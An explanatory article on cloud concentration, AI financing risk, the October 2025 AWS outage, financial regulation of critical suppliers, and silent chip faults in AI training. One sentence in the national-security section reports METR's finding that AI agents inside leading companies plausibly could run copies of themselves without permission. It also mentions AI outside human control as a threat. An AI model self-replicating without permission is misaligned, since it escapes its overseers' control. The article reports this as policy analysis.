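# Safety of large computing systems and next-generation AI as an industrial and national-security concern

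## How safe computing became a matter of economic and national security

Banks, hospitals, power grids and armed forces run much of their daily work on large computing systems, which consist of data centres, networks and software. Since about 2023, many of these organisations have also begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) models, programs that learn from data and whose behaviour not even their developers can fully predict. Governments long left the dependability of such systems to the companies that sold and bought them. By 2026, central banks, finance ministries and defence departments treated it as their own concern, because one supplier's failure can stop many organisations at once and because hostile states or criminal groups can attack the systems or use them as weapons.

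### Terms

Specialists distinguish four terms that ordinary speech often confuses. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should, over time and under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whether intended or not. Security is protection against deliberate attempts, by people or programs, to misuse, damage or steal a system. Assurance is evidence and argument good enough to justify relying on a system for a given use.

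An office lift that answers every call within a minute for ten years is reliable, but it is unsafe if its doors have no sensor and close on whatever stands between them. An overly sensitive sensor that makes the lift park at the nearest floor several times a day with its doors open would make it safe but unreliable. Either lift is insecure if the control panel in the basement opens with the factory password, even if no intruder ever finds it. Assurance depends on what the building's owner knows. A lift with no brake test on file may be sound, but the owner has no good reason to let people ride in it.

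The international standard on systems and software assurance defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" and calls for stronger grounds as dependence grows. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel that Congress set up in 2018, adopted the phrase in its 2021 report. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of that report, frames the question for officials as how much confidence in a machine is enough in the circumstances.

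A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing power, storage and software from its own data centres over the internet. It usually divides each region into availability zones, each with its own power and network, so that a fault in one zone should leave the others running. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its model weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret and let customers use the model only through a chat window or a programming interface. Others publish the weights, and these models are called open-weight models. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with software tools over many steps. For example, an agent might handle a refund by looking up the order, paying the refund and closing the case, whereas a chatbot might draft a letter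 about it.

### Many customers, few suppliers

Amazon (26%), Microsoft (19%) and Google (16%) together sell about 61% of the world's cloud infrastructure services, according to the Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The market was worth $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% from a year earlier, and AI-specific services made up about a third of it. A firm that buys its ordinary computing from one supplier and its AI from another may therefore have both running in the same buildings.

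Banks and insurers have relied on even fewer providers. Claims Journal's *Tech Giants Face More BOE Scrutiny Under Supplier Risk Rules* (2024) cites a 2020 Bank of England survey in which about 70% of the British banks and 80% of the insurers that used the cloud for infrastructure relied on just two. That survey is old, and cloud spending has more than doubled in the past two years. A more recent European Central Bank analysis, reported in Playtech.ro's *Băncile pot fi date peste cap și fără hackeri*, found that about a fifth of IT incidents at euro-area banks from January 2025 to September 2026 began at an outside supplier. Most major incidents did little damage, and malicious acts caused relatively few of them. Although most incidents start inside the bank, those that start at suppliers worry regulators because a fault there can affect several banks at once.

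On 20 October 2026, a power fault in a single Google Cloud availability zone in London disrupted banks, courts and websites across Britain. The app and cards of the financial firm Revolut were still not fully working at five in the afternoon. The outage was much smaller than Amazon's in October 2025. Neely (2026), in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, points out that a rival, Monzo, had built an entirely separate backup bank for outages, so the damage had as much to do with design as with bad luck.

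Dependence on AI is growing fast but seems weaker than dependence on cloud providers. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share that had rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the October release that the six-survey average for firms with 250 or more staff had reached 40.7%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the share of firms using AI at 69%, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Part of the gap is probably due to the many firms with fewer than five employees in the Census panel. The same executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten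 reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. All these surveys measure use, and a firm can use AI without depending on it. At the start of 2026, most firms could probably have managed for a day without AI, but far fewer could have managed without their cloud provider.

### Why a supplier spends too little on safety

The economic argument for government involvement is that suppliers lack a full incentive to prevent failures, because a supplier bears only part of the loss that its failure causes. This gap in incentives would make concentration matter more.

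In a hypothetical example, a cloud provider serves 200 firms and has a 10% chance each year of a serious outage. An outage costs £400 million in total, of which the provider bears £40 million through contractual refunds and the firms bear £360 million. A fully independent backup system would cost £15 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an outage to 2%. This reduction of 8 percentage points would save the provider and the firms a combined average of £32 million a year, more than twice the cost of the backup. The provider's own share of that saving would be only £3.2 million a year, so a provider that considers only its own finances will not build the backup.

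Let *L* be the total loss from an outage, *s* the supplier's share of that loss, *d* the amount by which a safeguard lowers the yearly probability of an outage, and *c* the safeguard's yearly cost. The safeguard is worth having if *dL* > *c*, but the supplier gains from it only if *sdL* > *c*. With the numbers above, a safeguard that costs between £3.2 million and £32 million a year is worth having, but the supplier would lose money by paying for it.

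Customers don't pay for the backup themselves, even though they would gain from it. The provider needs another £11.8 million a year to break even, or £59,000 from each of the 200 firms, and each firm would save £144,000 on average. But a customer can seldom inspect a provider's backup arrangements well enough to know what the extra money bought. Each firm also does better if it leaves the other 199 to pay, since the backup protects all of them alike. And with so few suppliers, customers have little influence over a provider when they threaten to leave.

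A large provider may well run its machines better than its customers would run their own, and the European Central Bank accepts, according to Playtech.ro, that outsourcing can improve security. This is compatible with the argument, which is only that suppliers stop short of the level of safety that everyone together would pay for. A stronger objection is that an outage also damages a supplier's reputation, which would raise *s*. But Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39.3% in the third quarter of 2026, within a year of the October 2025 outage. This was its fastest growth in almost five years, so no penalty is visible, although demand for AI may have hidden one.

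Concentration also makes losses happen all at once. If the 200 firms each ran their own computers, with the same 10% chance of a £2 million failure, about 20 would fail in a typical year, at different times, and lose about £40 million in total. With one shared provider, the average yearly loss is still £40 million, but the firms typically lose nothing in nine years out of ten and £400 million in the other. Simultaneous failures are also harder for customers to work around, because someone whose bank is down can use a card from another bank only if that bank is still running.

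British regulators have acted on this reasoning. Since 13 July 2026 the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have jointly overseen units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which the Treasury designated as "critical third parties". The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that disruption at such a supplier could affect many firms or markets at the same time. The suppliers must identify and manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The European Union had designated 19 technology firms in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). The British powers cover only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, and the banks stay responsible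 for their own arrangements. No company whose main business is selling AI models is on the British list, but Neely sees the same arrangement forming around those models, in which the firm that uses a model is answerable to its customers for something it cannot supervise.

### The Bank of England's warning

On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England linked these dependencies to a financial one. Its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that AI investment has supported global growth, but that companies now finance it in "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" ways, so stress in one area can spread more easily to another. The main borrowers are the hyperscalers, the handful of companies with the largest data centres. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that their AI-related bond issues will more than double in 2026 to over $305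 billion, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. Including off-balance-sheet commitments and other obligations, their financial exposure exceeds $4 trillion, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*.

Financing becomes circular when, for instance, the chipmaker Nvidia guarantees the obligations of other companies in the AI supply chain, some of which buy its chips. If AI earns less than investors expect, the customer and its guarantor get into financial trouble at the same time. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) identified another weakness, that companies may issue long-term debt to buy chips with short and uncertain working lives.

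The July report lists five AI hyperscalers: Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Four of them are the companies the Treasury had designated as critical to British finance. Banks and investors are thus exposed to the same few firms both as suppliers of computing and as borrowers. A serious failure of AI systems could interrupt services and also lower the revenues that lenders are counting on.

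The Bank also discussed operational risks in its November report, saying that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, alone and in groups, and that common technologies and providers were tying financial firms more closely together. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank said recent outages at Microsoft and Google showed the need to avoid relying on a single provider of critical software. The Bank found the British financial system resilient and the spillovers between markets limited so far, and it did not forecast a crash. On the same day, it set out plans to lower the capital requirements of British lenders.

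### The national-security argument

Security officials became concerned with safe computing for different reasons. They argue that armed forces rely on computing and AI systems, that adversaries can attack those systems, that people can use AI as a weapon, and that an AI system may do harm nobody intended.

The 2021 Commission wrote most about reliance on AI. NSCAI reasoned that if AI systems often fail to work as designed, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them, so safety was a condition of military usefulness. The systems of the day were prone to failure near the limits of their competence, and those limits were hard to identify in advance. It is less clear how far armed forces already depend on the most capable models. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, one of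 the US nuclear-weapons laboratories, complained that the defence establishment had little ability to use those models for its most consequential work because it lacked computing equipment and quick procurement. The argument about reliance was therefore still partly a forecast at that time, at least for frontier models.

An attack on an AI system can mean tricking the model with misleading inputs, stealing its weights or disabling the data centre where it runs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, using anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They recommend building AI infrastructure far from population centres. If their prediction is right, even a commercial data centre is a possible military target.

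By 2024 attention had moved towards weapons and accidents. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, separated catastrophic risks from existential ones by how far states can cope with them. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response and is at first beyond control, while an existential event overwhelms every state and ends in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Its examples of AI catastrophes were biological weapons, financial meltdowns from automated trading and accidental exchanges of fire that begin in command-and-control systems. The causes it listed included competitive pressure and "systemic underinvestment in technical safety R&D", a concern economists also raise.

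CNAS also judged in 2024 that AI did not yet significantly change the risk of catastrophe in any one domain. That judgement now looks outdated for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government as CAISI does in the US, found that the frontier models of spring 2026 could carry out multi-stage attacks that would take skilled professionals days. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, finished a reverse-engineering task in under eleven minutes, compared with about twelve hours for a human expert. AISI's test networks had no active defenders, as the Bank of England noted in July, so the results do not prove that the models could break into a well-guarded bank. AI also helps defenders. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual rate. But hurried repairs can cause outages, and the Bank expected more such outages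 in every scenario it considered.

Unintended harm is the hardest part to fit into older defence thinking, which assumes a human opponent. Generous and colleagues describe an AI system outside human control as a new kind of threat that a state might be unable to deter. The available evidence supports a weaker claim. In May 2026 the research organisation METR concluded that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the means to run copies of themselves without permission, though not robustly. CNAS pointed to more ordinary routes to disaster, such as operators trusting a machine too much or losing the skills to work without it.

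*Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, uses a formula that security analysts have long relied on: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. AI may raise all three factors by making attackers more capable, making systems harder to understand and leaving less time to respond. In a hypothetical case where each factor rose by half, the risk would more than triple, since 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 3.4. Nobody can measure the factors that precisely, and they are not independent, but the formula is a useful reminder that moderate increases in each can multiply into a large increase in risk.

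### Secrecy, racing and proof

The main objection to treating AI safety as national security is that security language can justify conduct that makes systems less safe, such as secrecy and racing. Executive Order 14409, the US order on frontier models with strong cyber capabilities, sets its threshold in classified terms, so outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible. According to HFES's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) Releases Final Report and Recommendations*, the 2021 Commission wanted $32 billion a year for AI innovation by 2026 to win an AI race. The Commission's members, listed in NSCAI's *Final Report*, included executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which strengthens the objection because these companies stand to gain from government spending on AI. Generous and colleagues concede that their own proposal for constant weapons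 innovation could invite a destabilising arms race.

Defenders of the security approach reply that no customer has demanded stricter proof of safety than the military. Since 1969, the US Department of Defense has had a system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, which requires contractors to identify hazards, rate them by severity and probability, and have a responsible official formally accept any remaining risk. An AI company that had to meet such a standard would face more scrutiny than the civilian market now applies. The military's habit of asking for proof supports the defenders' argument, but it may not be possible to supply that proof for AI. NSCAI itself found that established testing methods were not sufficient for AI and that agencies had no common measures of trustworthiness. The concern about secrecy also remains, because a test report that satisfies a defence ministry may stay classified,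 so a hospital running the same model could not learn from it.

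## Failure spreading through a cloud: Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, publishes accounts of its worst failures, so customers and competitors can learn from them, which they cannot do with a classified test report. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (AWS, 2025) traces an outage of fourteen and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025 to an empty address record. The fault was in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025), a news site for software engineers, describes as AWS's most popular region. AWS lists 18 accounts of this kind since 2011, and 11 of them have Northern Virginia or its older label, US-East, in the title, though a busier region would probably have more large failures anyway.

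### How the address record became empty

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the names of internet services into the numerical addresses where data is sent. Before connecting to a service, a program looks up its name on a DNS server, and it usually stores the answer for a short time to avoid repeating the lookup. If the name's record is empty, the program has nowhere to send its request, even when every machine behind the name is working.

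DynamoDB is a database service that stores data for AWS's customers and many of AWS's own services. Requests reach it through a large and changing fleet of load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers. AWS uses a two-part software system to maintain DynamoDB's hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which specifies which load balancers each DynamoDB address should use and how to divide traffic among them. The DNS Enactor applies the plan. AWS runs an Enactor in each of three availability zones so that updates continue if one zone fails.

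On the night of 19 October, two of the Enactors interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in force and began applying it to one address after another. Unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans. The second Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The second Enactor then began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
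4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and wrote its old plan over the new one.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. Every numerical address for the regional service disappeared, and the system ended up in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. The first Enactor had checked the age of its plan only once, at the start, and that check was out of date by the time the Enactor wrote to the main address. A second check at the moment of writing, or a rule against deleting a plan still in use, would probably have prevented the outage. Engineers try to rule out errors of this kind with mathematical proofs about cloud software.

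### From the database to servers and load balancers

The failure then spread to two other parts of the cloud. Times are in Pacific time, eight hours behind London, so the outage began as the British working day was starting.

| Trouble | Began | Ended | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB unreachable | 11:48 pm | 2:40 am | Engineers restored the DNS records |
| Errors when launching new servers | 11:48 pm | 1:50 pm | Engineers restarted machines, cleared backlogs and gradually lifted limits on requests |
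| Connection errors at load balancers | 5:30 am | 9:36 am | Engineers switched off automatic failover |

Engineers had traced the fault to DNS by 12:38 am. A temporary fix let some internal services reconnect by 1:15 am, and the full records were restored at 2:25 am. Customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes, as their stored copies of the empty record expired. Amazon's same-day statement gives slightly different times, saying that engineers had found the cause by 12:26 am and that all services were back to normal by 3:01 pm.

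AWS also rents out virtual servers, each of which runs on a physical machine. A management program holds a "lease" on every physical machine and renews it every few minutes with a check that needs DynamoDB. When DynamoDB became unreachable, the checks failed and the leases began to lapse. Existing virtual servers kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

At 2:25 am the program began renewing leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts expired before it could finish them, and each expired attempt added more work to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse. Suppose, for illustration, that such a program handles 1,000 renewals a minute and that an attempt expires after five minutes. If 3,000 machines are waiting, it renews all their leases in time. If 100,000 are waiting, only the first 5,000 attempts finish in time. Every later attempt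 expires before the program reaches it and returns to the back of the queue, so the program keeps running at full speed without renewing any more leases.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming requests at 4:14 am and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied the queues. All leases were back by 5:28 am. But new servers also need network settings before they can communicate, and the system that distributes those settings had its own backlog, which lasted until 10:36 am.

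That second backlog brought down load balancers too. A monitoring system was putting new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so its health checks on them alternately failed and passed, and it repeatedly removed working machines and returned them. This extra work slowed the health checks and triggered an automatic failover between availability zones, which took more healthy capacity out of use. Connection errors stopped at 9:36 am, when engineers switched the failover off. They turned it back on at 2:09 pm.

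Restoring the DNS records took 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the after-effects lasted about another twelve hours. Work that normally arrived steadily had piled up while the database was unavailable, and each backlog that engineers cleared sent a surge of work into the next system. They also had to hold back customers' requests for hours so that the systems could catch up.

The outage also had effects outside Virginia. Some customers could not sign in to AWS's control panel in other regions, and in every region some users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, lost access because a defect made it depend on a login system in Virginia. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but an account-data system then returned invalid data, which caused the site to lock out legitimate customers. The site was designed to bypass that system if a request to it failed, but not if it returned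 invalid data.

In response, AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race condition. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can lose in a failover and to add tests of the lease-recovery process. Other services' dependence on DynamoDB was an old problem. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a failure of the same database in the same region in September 2015, which also spread to other services. InformationWeek's *Amazon Disruption Produces Cloud Outage Spiral* reported that the 2015 failure affected 35 of the 117 services AWS then offered.

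### Why backups fail together

Backups are useful because several independent components seldom fail at once. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several components meant to back each other up. Engineers often estimate the danger with a formula that comes from nuclear safety. For three backups,

P(all fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)³

where *p* is the chance that any one of them fails in a given period and β is the share of failures that have a common cause. The first term covers faults that hit all three at once. The second is the chance that all three fail separately, which requires three unrelated failures and therefore multiplies three small numbers. The sum is approximate because it ignores the tiny overlap between the two.

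If *p* is 1% and β is zero, the chance of losing all three backups is one in a million. If β is 10%, the chance is about one in a thousand, because the first term alone is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. A fourth identical backup would barely change that figure, because it shrinks only the second term, which is already negligible. Halving β would halve the risk. Even a β of one in ten thousand doubles the chance of total failure compared with fully independent backups. Buyers of backup systems should therefore ask what the copies have in common before considering how many to buy.

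The three Enactors show how hard that is to answer. None of them had broken down. The fault came from an interaction between two of them, so a single Enactor could not have produced it. The availability zones also shared a DNS plan, which AWS writes for the whole region to make capacity easier to manage. The regional address disappeared for customers in every zone, even though the zones themselves had power. Separate zones are a good defence against a local power cut, though an attack could physically destroy more than one. They gave no protection against a bad regional record, for which β was in effect 100%.

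Backups may also protect only some of the systems a service depends on. During the Spanish and Portuguese blackout of 28 April 2025, generators kept the data centres of major banks running, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Many customers still could not pay, because phone networks were down and shop terminals had run out of battery or lost their connection.

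The faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024 is a purer case of common-cause failure. CrowdStrike's program runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks, and the update made it read past the end of a list, which crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, under 1% of all Windows computers, but airlines, hospitals and banks owned many of them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not help machines that had already crashed and could not start properly. Technicians had to repair many of these one by one, whereas Amazon's engineers could restore one central record for everybody. Amazon's failure, however, stayed mostly within one region, while a company that had spread its Windows servers over three cloud providers could have lost all of them to the CrowdStrike update, because each server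 ran the same program.

### What the outage cost

The most widely quoted figures on the Amazon outage are counts of complaints. Downdetector, a website where people report faulty online services, received more than 17 million reports about it. One person can file several reports and most people file none, so the total only roughly indicates how widely people noticed the outage, and it does not measure financial losses.

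CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated that the outage affected more than 2,000 large organisations and possibly 70,000 in all, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*. CyberCube put insured losses between $38 million and $581 million, and Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) reports a likely figure of about $40 million. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest 500 US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. That estimate includes uninsured losses, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the CrowdStrike failure was almost certainly much more expensive.

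Insured losses understate what customers lost because policies often pay only after a waiting period, as Coyer and Alafriz explain in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (2025). Under a policy with an eight-hour wait, a shop that lost only the three hours when DynamoDB was unreachable would receive nothing. Contracts with cloud providers also offered little relief, and smaller firms have little power to negotiate better terms. This supports the assumption that a supplier bears only a small share of the loss it causes, although nobody has published a measurement of Amazon's share.

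Official data from European finance are more reassuring. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major computing incidents in 2025, and outside parties caused 29% of them. The European Supervisory Authorities highlighted peaks in February, April and May and examined a failure of the euro area's payment system and the Iberian blackout more closely, but did not discuss the Amazon outage. About half of the reports put the cost at zero or less than €1,000, and another 15% left it blank. Some of the zeros are probably wrong, because firms should have counted staff time spent on an incident. Still, the outage seems to have been costly for European finance but well short of a crisis.

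### What regulators can compel

The EU and Britain had both legislated on such dependence before the outage. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires financial firms to withstand and recover from computing failures, keep a register of their contracts for computing services and report major incidents within 24 hours of noticing them. The registers let supervisors see which suppliers many firms share. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) says that the authorities also considered how easily customers could replace each supplier when deciding which ones to designate as critical.

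The European Supervisory Authorities published their list of 19 critical suppliers on 18 November 2025, 29 days after the outage. Work on the designations had begun in April, according to their *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026), so the list was not a reaction to the outage. Besides Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it includes IBM, Bloomberg, Tata Consultancy Services, the London Stock Exchange Group and the French telecoms company Orange, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

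The European Banking Authority leads the oversight of all 19. Article 35 of DORA, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022), lets it demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes, such as removing a single point of failure. A supplier that refuses information or access faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a supplier with €100 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day and €500 million in total, or half a percent of a year's turnover.

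No such penalty applies to a supplier that rejects a recommendation, although it must report what it has done in response. Supervisors can still put indirect pressure on suppliers, because DORA lets national authorities order banks, as a last resort, to suspend or end their use of a supplier. That threat is not very credible against a company on which hundreds of banks depend, since carrying it out could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

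The British regime took longer to start but allows regulators to set binding rules. Its detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury had designated no providers by the time of the outage. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee said that the government must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). The Treasury made its first four designations in July and added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). These five sell services such as investment software, market data and payment processing.

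British regulators can gather information and make and enforce rules for designated suppliers, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Their requirements can include tests against disaster scenarios, incident reports in stages, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The underlying Act also lets regulators direct a supplier to take particular steps, censure it publicly or restrict its services to financial firms.

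Neither regime had a long record by late 2026. EU examination teams were in their first full year of work, and the European Commission is expected to review the designation criteria in 2027, according to Mondaq's *ESMA Published Its Work Programme For 2027*. British regulators were still asking who should pay, and opened a consultation on fees on 24 November 2026, with replies due by 19 January 2027, as Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports. Suppliers had earlier pressed for lower compliance costs, while the firms that depend on them wanted more accountability and information. The Treasury Committee has since welcomed the first designations but said specific AI companies may also need designating, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

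Clancy and Pielichata, in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026), raise the objection that EU regulators may still have limited control over cloud providers, even though the Dora list includes some of their European subsidiaries. The October outage somewhat supports this objection, because the fault was in Virginia and some of its effects reached every region. An inspector in Dublin or London is unlikely to have found a race condition that Amazon's own engineers had missed. A regulator could more plausibly have asked Amazon to rehearse a restart after a long loss of DynamoDB, which might have exposed the missing recovery procedure. The rehearsal could have shortened the last twelve hours of the outage, though it would not have prevented the first three.

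### One cloud or several

Under both regimes, each bank must still decide how much to spend on alternatives. The simplest is a second region of the same provider. During the outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in several regions could still use the copies outside Virginia, although changes to and from Virginia arrived late. Such a delay hardly matters for a photo album but can be serious for a bank account, because two regions with different records of the balance might each allow the same money to be spent.

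A second provider offers protection against faults that cross regions. On 29 October 2025, nine days after Amazon's outage, a mistaken configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, Microsoft's network for delivering websites and applications, according to Actuarial Review. A firm that could run everything on either cloud would have kept operating through both outages, but one that used Amazon for payments and Azure Front Door for its login page could have been disrupted twice.

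Suppose each of two providers is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, and their failures are independent. A service that can run fully on either provider is down for about half a minute a year, while one that needs both is down for more than seventeen hours. If the mechanism for switching between providers is out of order 0.05% of the time and stops the service whenever it fails, it becomes a common cause of failure and raises the first service's downtime from half a minute to more than four hours a year.

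Automatic failover between two clouds could itself take healthy capacity out of service, as automatic failover did to Amazon's load balancers during the outage. Customers who run on two clouds must also pay for spare capacity, train staff on both systems, keep data synchronized and give up features that only one provider offers. If thousands of customers moved at the same moment, the second provider might not have enough capacity for them.

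Some firms accept these costs. Form3, which processes payments for banks, runs its service on several clouds at once and says this keeps payments moving when one provider fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Every cloud handles real traffic all the time, so the firm should discover a broken backup before it needs it. The expense is probably justified for a payment processor, but most firms would do better with a second region and a rehearsed plan for a day without their provider. Banks could also follow Monzo, which has a small backup bank that runs separate software and offers only essential services. This costs less than a full duplicate and shares fewer faults with the main system, so it also lowers β.

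## Computers that give wrong answers without warning: faulty chips in AI training

A backup helps only if someone notices that the main system has failed, but a slightly defective processor can run for months, passing its health checks while occasionally returning a wrong number. Engineers call it silent data corruption when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without an error message. This is a particular worry in AI training, where tens of thousands of processors work on one calculation for weeks and each step builds on the one before.

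### How a chip gets a sum wrong

A processor contains billions of transistors, tiny switches that represent numbers as patterns of ones and zeros. Its clock ticks more than a billion times a second, and at each tick the chip records the state of the switches. If one switch is a little slow, its signal can arrive after the tick, and the chip records a 0 instead of a 1. This may happen only with certain numbers, or only when the chip is hot or its voltage is low. Some chips leave the factory with such a flaw, and others develop it with age.

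Memory is easier to protect than arithmetic. A memory chip should return the number that went in, so it can store a few extra check bits and compare them later. An arithmetic unit produces a new number, and there is nothing to compare it with unless the system does a second calculation.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes one such fault at Facebook, now Meta. Files were disappearing from a database, although no machine had logged an error. The engineers eventually found a single processor core that gave the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1⁵² right. Software that used this calculation to work out file sizes took 0 to mean that a file was empty and skipped it. The engineers had to search 430,000 lines of machine-level code to find the faulty instruction.

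Most software relies on the assumption that a processor either works or stops. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported in *Cores that don't count* that this assumption was no longer safe at Google, where they found a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines. Facebook's tests of hundreds of thousands of machines had found hundreds of faulty processors, a similar rate.

### Rare in one machine, routine in a fleet

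Meta (2025) reports that about one device in a thousand now has a silent fault, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about. It attributes the higher rate to the denser circuits of AI chips. If a share *p* of processors is defective and the defects are independent, the chance that a job on *n* processors includes at least one defective processor is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, that is 0.8% for a server with eight processors and 63% for a job on 1,000. A job on 16,384 would have about 16 defective processors on average, and about a one-in-13-million chance of having none. Testing beforehand removes many defective processors, so the real number should be lower.

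Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 47 were planned. The other 419 averaged one every 3.1 hours. GPUs and their memory caused 268 of these, or 64%. The paper gives this share as 58.7% because its table lists the 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the unplanned total, when they are 35.3%.

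At the Llama 3 rate per GPU, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes. The real interval may be shorter. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a projection from Meta's clusters of one failure every 14 minutes at 131,072 GPUs, compared with one every 23 minutes at the Llama 3 rate.

Only six of the 419 interruptions, or one every nine days, came from silent data corruption. Google had expected one every week or two when it trained the first Gemini models, according to *Gemini* (2023). But the six are only the errors that somebody noticed. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million monitored GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Only three of them had caused a visible failure. If Meta also missed five for every one it saw, the Llama 3 run had about 30 more. That is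 a rough guess, since the hardware and detection methods differed.

### Checkpoints and their blind spot

Most interruptions to a training run are obvious. In synchronous training, each group of processors uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model's weights should change. The groups average these proposed changes, called gradients, and all apply the same update before the next step begins. If one processor crashes, the others have to wait. Operators therefore save the run's state periodically as a checkpoint. After a crash, they replace the broken machine and restart from the last checkpoint.

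Saving too often wastes time on saves, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a crash. Let *S* be the time a save takes, *M* the mean time between interruptions and *T* the interval between saves. The share of time lost is roughly

*S*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The second term assumes that a crash comes, on average, halfway through an interval. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives *T* ≈ √(2*SM*), a formula John W. Young published in 1974. With a one-minute save and the Llama 3 interruption rate, the best interval is about 19 minutes and the loss is about 10%, plus restart time. Meta reported spending more than 90% of the time on useful training, so each save probably paused training for less than a minute.

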